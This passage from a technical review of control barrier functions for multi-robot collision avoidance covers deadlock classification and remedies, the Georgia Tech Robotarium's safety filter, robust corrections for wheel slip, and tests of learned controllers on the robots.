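They then compared several methods on 100 random layouts of five identical robots in a circular enclosure. In one decentralized method, the predictor-corrector, each robot solves a QP for the whole team without knowing the others' nominal commands. It then corrects for the difference between the accelerations it predicted and those it measures. A simpler related method also plans for the whole team but omits this correction.

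| Method | Runs with an infeasible QP | Runs that never finished | Mean time to finish | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0 | 0 | 13.0 s | 22.2 s |
| Equal split | 32 | 4 | 17.3 s | 84.8 s |
| Each robot takes the full duty | 27 | 3 | 17.4 s | 67.2 s |
| Team plan without correction | 0 | 4 | 14.6 s | 31.3 s |
| Predictor-corrector | 0 | 0 | 12.8 s | 23.8 s |

The times exclude the unfinished runs, in which the robots had permanently blocked one another. The predictor-corrector matched the centralized QP without communication, but it needs measurements or estimates of the neighbours' accelerations. Jankovic and Santillo also have no general proof that it satisfies the true constraints for more than two robots. The team plan without correction left robots stuck in four runs, even though it always had a solution.

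### Three types of deadlock

A robot is in deadlock if it is stationary and its command is zero but its nominal controller's command is not. Wang and colleagues classify deadlocks by the set of accelerations that a robot's constraints allow, which is a region bounded by straight lines. A linear program finds δ, the smallest amount that must be added to every constraint's bound for some command to satisfy all the constraints. If δ is negative, every bound could be tightened by up to |δ| and some command would still satisfy them all.

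In a type 1 deadlock, δ is negative and the zero command sits at a corner of the region, so two constraints hold the robot in place. In type 2, δ is negative and the zero command sits on an edge, so only one constraint blocks the robot. In type 3, δ is zero or positive, so the robot has no spare room. The paper's pseudocode reverses the sign and checks for types 1 and 2 when δ is positive. Code that followed it literally would treat every deadlock with spare room as type 3 and leave the robot stuck.

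The remedy is based on traffic rules. For type 2 deadlock, the robot adds a leftward component, relative to its goal direction, to its nominal command. For type 1, it raises the gain for the neighbour on its left and lowers the gain for the one on its right. Because all robots veer to the same side, they circle each other clockwise, whereas random perturbations could leave them still blocking one another. Two simulations, one for each type, show robots escaping deadlock this way.

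Wang and colleagues state that the method resolves types 1 and 2, but their proof shows only that the robot's next command is not zero, not that the robot reaches its goal or avoids getting stuck again. The argument for type 1 also has a weak point. Among robots at rest, the zero command lies exactly on a constraint's edge only if h is zero. The gain multiplies h³, so changing it then has no effect. In practice robots only approach this limit, so changing the gain can still have an effect if the detector triggers slightly early.

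The method has no effect on type 3 because no permitted perturbation exists. Wang and colleagues also concede that livelock, endless motion without progress, remains possible because the filter has no information about the nominal controller's objective. They suggest combining the certificates with navigation functions, which would restrict robots to directions that bring them closer to their goals.

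### Deadlock as a balance of forces

In *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) explain why robots get stuck. They study single integrators without speed limits, each solving its own QP with an equal split. At the optimum, each robot's command is its nominal command plus a push away from every neighbour whose constraint is active. In deadlock, these pushes exactly cancel the pull towards the goal, and the neighbours with active constraints are exactly Ds away. A deadlocked team is therefore always on the edge of the safe set.

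Some starting positions always lead to deadlock. This happens when two robots and their goals lie on one line and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. Giving one robot a more aggressive nominal controller does not help, because neither the nominal commands nor the QP produces any sideways motion. The two single integrators driving at each other in the earlier example were heading for this deadlock. Three robots with identical controllers also deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle with goals on the opposite side.

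For two robots, the set of deadlocked positions has measure zero, so a pair placed at random would almost never start in deadlock. Deadlock still matters because the filter can steer robots into such a set. In experiments by Grover and colleagues, three wheeled Khepera robots deadlocked and needed manual help. A pair of these robots deadlocked only if their headings were perfectly aligned, which was hard to arrange because of sensor noise, so the two-robot test of the remedy started from a staged deadlock.

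Grover and colleagues reject small perturbations as a remedy because the robots then return to the QP that caused the deadlock. In their three-phase method, the robots follow the QP until they detect a deadlock, rotate around their common centre at exactly the safety distance until they have swapped places, and then drive to their goals under their nominal controllers alone. For two robots, they prove that the distance between them does not shrink in the last phase and that both reach their goals. They describe the extension to three robots as trivial, but it handles only the arrangement in which every pair is at the safety distance. Simulations and Khepera tests succeeded for both team sizes. The rotation keeps the deadlocked robots apart from one another but does not account for other robots nearby.

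## The Robotarium's safety layer and its correction for disturbances

The Robotarium, Georgia Tech's remote-access laboratory of small wheeled robots, has for years applied barrier certificates to controllers that its users write. A user tests a controller in a simulator and uploads it. The robots run the experiment and return to their chargers, and the user receives the data and a video. Egerstedt's group described a tabletop prototype, 130 by 90 cm, in 2016. According to THE Journal's *New Facility Enables Remote Users to Control Robot Swarms* (2017), more than 100 research groups had used it by the time the full-size laboratory opened in August 2017.

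In *Robotarium*, a talk published three years later, Egerstedt (2020) counted about 1,200 registered users, 40 percent of whom had never run an experiment. Groups outside Georgia Tech had published more than 100 peer-reviewed papers with experiments from the laboratory. Egerstedt also recalled that users' code began breaking robots about six months after the opening, once submissions picked up. A teaching laboratory can prevent this by letting students adjust only a few settings, but a research laboratory has to accept code that may be bad or even written to cause collisions.

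Egerstedt gave three reasons why standard collision avoidance did not suit the Robotarium. First, the robots are densely packed, and methods that repel them with a force that grows steeply at short range keep them too far apart. Second, the robots can cooperate, but most methods assume that the other robot may do anything. Third, the operators do not know what a user's code is meant to achieve, so the avoidance method cannot use the robots' goals. Barrier certificates need only the robots' states and the current commands from the user's code.

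In the same talk, Egerstedt said that cybersecurity remained a worry, in contrast to "a physical security that we solved with these control barrier functions". The group's papers support a weaker claim. Robots still collided under the original filter, and a corrected version prevented collisions in a demanding test but lost one of the original's guarantees.

### The layer that runs on the server

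In *The Robotarium*, Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016) describe a check made before any robot moves. The server simulates the submitted code 50 times, adding random errors to the robots' motion, their starting positions and the camera's readings. It then adds up the kinetic energy D that the robots lose in collisions and computes a safety score of 1 − D/D_max, where D_max is the most damage the operators will accept. Code that causes minor collisions can therefore still have a positive score. Each robot also gets its own score, and if all the scores are positive, the user may switch the barrier filter off. Otherwise the filter stays on, although by 2020 users could also try to persuade the operators by email that their code was safe.

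The filter is a single QP for the whole team, which the server solves using positions from an overhead camera. It treats the robots as single integrators and applies the squared-distance constraint to each pair. The walls need constraints too. In their earlier paper, Pickem and colleagues use one function for each pair of opposite walls. For a robot at horizontal position x between a left wall at B_l and a right wall at B_r, it is

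h = (B_r − x)(x − B_l).

The function h is positive between the walls and zero at each wall. In the 1.3 m wide prototype, a robot 5 cm from the right wall has h = 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.0625 m². With a gain of 1 per second, it may approach the wall at no more than about 0.05 m/s, half its top speed.

This filter is centralized and models the robots as single integrators, unlike the decentralized double-integrator version of 2017. The single-integrator model is more reasonable for 60 g robots moving at 0.1 m/s than for heavy or fast ones. Standing still is always a valid command here for robots that start safely apart, so the QP always has a solution. The computation took 5.6 ms for 10 robots and 11.6 ms for 40, but 78 ms for 100, which is too slow for the laboratory's target of 30 updates per second.

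The server must also convert the QP's velocities into wheel speeds. The robots cannot move sideways, but a point slightly ahead of a robot's axle can move in any direction, because turning the robot swings that point to the side. The robot's forward speed is the component of the desired velocity along its heading, and its turning rate is the sideways component divided by the distance from the axle to the point.

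The barrier then keeps these points apart, not the robots' bodies. If each point lies a distance d from the centre of its robot, two centres can be up to 2d closer together than the points are. The conversion can also produce speeds that the wheels cannot reach. Martinez and Lee (2026), in *Density-Driven Area Coverage for Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems with Safety Guarantee*, simulated five robots with a filter that kept their planned paths apart and a separate controller for following those paths within the robots' speed limits. The robots came closer together than the required distance in all five trials, but never did so when the filter acted directly on the forward and turning speeds, with the speed limits as constraints in the QP.

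### Wheel slip and the four corners

The safety proof assumes that robots move exactly as commanded, but on the Robotarium, wheels slip and the wireless network loses packets. Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019) report in *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* that two years after the laboratory opened, it still needed an operator to mark experiments with collisions so that they could be run again.

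Their remedy is a robust barrier function, whose constraint must hold for every disturbance in a stated set. They model a disturbance as an error in the speed of each wheel, of up to ψ in either direction. With one axis for each wheel, the possible errors fill a square. The tightened constraint for a pair is

(rate of change of h due to the commands) ≥ −γh³ − (lowest rate of change of h due to the errors).

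The server can compute the last term by evaluating only the four corners of the square, even though the square contains infinitely many errors. This works because the rate of change of h depends linearly on the error, and a linear function on a square takes its lowest value at a corner. The server uses the lowest of the four results, which is negative or zero, so subtracting it makes the constraint stricter. The same argument works for any set that is the convex hull of finitely many points (the smallest convex shape that contains them), and the extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of points. Earlier robust methods required a nonlinear optimization at every control step, which was too slow for the Robotarium.

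Emam and colleagues also changed the QP so that it solves for wheel speeds directly and includes the motors' limits. They placed the protected point at the centre of the robot, 3 cm ahead of the axle, which removes the gap between the point and the body. Their objective penalizes changes to forward speed more than changes to turning, so robots tend to steer around one another and deadlock less often.

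In the test, 22 robots stood in a circle, and each drove to the opposite side through the same central point. They repeated this over a long period, first with ψ set to zero and then with the correction:

| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Time in violation of the constraint | 138 s | 0 s |
| Average time to solve the QP | 4.0 ms | 4.5 ms |

The violations occurred mainly when the robots crowded together near the centre. The comparison is strong evidence that the correction works on real robots, and it adds only half a millisecond of computation. But the test conditions were unfavourable to the uncorrected filter. Both versions required the robots' centres to stay at least one robot diameter (12 cm) apart, which left no margin without the correction, so any slip near contact counted as a violation. Emam and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, keeping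 the uncorrected filter and increasing the safety distance.

The guarantee also covers only errors within the set. In the test, ψ was 5 radians per second (8 cm/s on the ground), a fifth of the wheels' top speed. If a lost packet left a robot driving at full speed when it should have stopped, the error would be five times ψ.

The printed formula also takes the lowest value of the two robots' combined response to a single error, as if their wheels always slipped in the same way. Two robots with the same heading would then slip together without changing the distance between them, so the safety margin would be zero. To cover independent slips, the server would have to find the worst corner for each robot separately and add the two results.

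### When standing still breaks the constraint

With the correction, standing still is no longer always a valid command. A pair may stand still only while γh³ is at least as large as the worst effect of the wheel errors. As the robots approach contact, h³ shrinks to zero but the effect of the errors does not, so the robots have to move apart.

For two robots facing each other, the worst case is that both roll forward at 8 cm/s, closing the gap at 16 cm/s. At contact, the constraint requires commands that would separate them at 16 cm/s. With the gain used in the test, the constraint doesn't allow them to stand still when their centres are less than about 30 cm apart. Two robots parked face to face at 20 cm would back away from each other even if the user's code commanded zero velocity.

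This also removes the guarantee that the QP has a solution. Suppose seven robots stand almost touching in a row, with neighbours either face to face or back to back. Each of the six neighbouring pairs has to separate at about 16 cm/s, so the two end robots have to move apart at about 96 cm/s, but at full speed they can move apart at only 80 cm/s.

Emam and colleagues state that including the motors' limits does not change their safety result, but this is true only while the QP has a solution. Robots that start well apart would end up in such a row only after severe slips, because the corrected constraint normally stops them much earlier. The example therefore doesn't mean that failures are frequent, but it shows that the corrected layer needs a fallback, which the original argument for standing still cannot provide.

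Martinez and Lee's controller stops a robot whenever its QP is infeasible. They acknowledge that stopping, like the braking remedy of 2017, does not guarantee that the barrier condition holds. In their five simulated trials, the QP was infeasible about 12 times per trial on average, and the robots never came too close.

### Probabilistic certificates and quadrotors

A worst-case margin can restrict robots more than necessary if large errors are rare. In *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates*, Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2020) instead require each pair of robots to be safe with at least a chosen probability, given uncertain measurements and motion. They convert this requirement into constraints that a QP can handle. A designer can then accept a small risk of collision to give the robots more freedom to move. But the chosen probability applies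 to one pair at one moment, so the risk over a whole experiment, in which many pairs may meet many times, can be higher.

Flying robots raise a different problem because their motors affect their position less directly than wheels do. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can move sideways. However, its full state and motor commands can be calculated from its position, its heading and their rates of change. In a separate 2017 paper, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt used this to write the barrier condition in terms of the planned flight path.

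Georgia Tech's *Robotarium*, a feature on the new laboratory, announced that remote flying experiments would begin within weeks, with a retractable net to protect walls and people. In the 2020 talk, Egerstedt showed early footage of quadrotors falling out of the air. A later clip showed Wang dragging one quadrotor through a group flying in a circle, while the barrier functions kept the quadrotors from colliding. The papers from 2025 and 2026 describe experiments with wheeled robots only.

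### Failures in daily operation

The best figure for the laboratory's day-to-day reliability comes from Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021), in *The Robotarium*, who describe how it came to run without constant supervision. In one year, about 26 of 3,402 submitted experiments (0.76 percent) failed and needed a person to intervene. Robust constraints were one of several improvements, along with a new robot and new software.

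This number counts every failure that needed a person, not only collisions, so the number of serious collisions may be much lower. It could also leave out minor collisions after which the robots carried on by themselves. It does show that by 2021 the laboratory rarely needed help, which was the practical aim of the 2019 correction.

*GTernal*, by Kim, Davis and colleagues, describes the laboratory's newer robot and reports a later trial in which ten of these robots ran for three days. They completed 453 experiments, of which 211 came from users and the rest were default programs that filled gaps in the queue. People had to intervene six times, each time because a robot had failed to charge. The team traced all six failures to errors in the motion-capture system during building work.

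The robots dock at their chargers without barrier functions, because the charging stations stand side by side and the safety filter would push robots away from their neighbours and off their targets. The filter is on while the robots drive to and from the chargers, and it can cause deadlock. If a robot stays in one place for too long without reaching its goal, the server temporarily gives it a random goal elsewhere in the arena. This works because the operators set the goals for these trips. Doing the same during a user's experiment would change the experiment.

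The filter needs accurate positions and a working network, and the correction for wheel slip does not protect against tracking errors or network failures. Kim, Davis and colleagues therefore gave the new robot seven distance sensors and a small QP of its own as a backup. In one test, four robots avoided three obstacles that the tracking system could not see. In another, three robots swapped places without colliding. The backup treats everything it detects as stationary, so it depends on other robots also running it and acting to avoid collisions.

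### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the Robotarium to test controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. The safety layer is well suited to this use because a trained controller's behavior is hard to predict. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a faster version of the Robotarium's simulator for such controllers. They cite the 2017 certificates as the source of the Robotarium's collision avoidance, but their simulator uses the corrected QP from 2019.

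They trained controllers with four learning methods on eight tasks, such as moving goods between zones and chasing prey, then ran them on the real robots more than 200 times and recorded no collisions. If the runs were independent, this result is still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 1.5 percent per run. But the sample is much larger than the single runs in the 2017 paper, and it includes controllers that the designers of the filter had never seen.

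Performance carried over to the real robots less reliably than safety did. In the chasing task, one method's controller averaged 4.4 catches in simulation and 1.4 on the robots, while another's average rose from 0.4 to 3.6. Jain and colleagues attribute such gaps to small differences in position that change how the prey reacts. They also found that the simulator and the laboratory use different solvers, which can return different commands for the same QP. This QP has at most one best solution, so the differences probably come from the solvers' numerical tolerances or from steps at which no solution exists.

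Although the filter is minimally invasive, it can also change the outcome of an experiment. *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025) describes a game in which three pursuers chase three evaders. The controllers were trained in a different simulator and then ran on the Robotarium, which imposed barrier functions that users could not modify. In the Robotarium's simulator, one game ended with the evaders in a corner because the filter kept the robots from passing one another in the tight space. The filter was therefore partly responsible for the pursuers' success in that game.

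The laboratory was still in use in September 2026, when Martinez and Lee reported experiments with five robots in its 3.2 by 2.0 m arena. Code had to pass a safety check in simulation before it could run on the robots. Their comparison controller, which filtered only the planned paths, failed this check, so they could not run it on the robots. In 2016, by contrast, users with low scores could run their code under the barrier filter.

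Martinez and Lee also allowed for the robots' movement between updates, which the continuous-time proof leaves out. Their robots' centres had to stay at least 20 cm apart. They added 1.6 cm for the distance between each robot's axle and its protected point, and 1.1 cm for the distance that two robots can cover in the 0.066 seconds between commands, so the filter used a minimum distance of 22.7 cm. Over five runs, the smallest distance between robots averaged 23.1 cm, and the laboratory's safety monitor never intervened.
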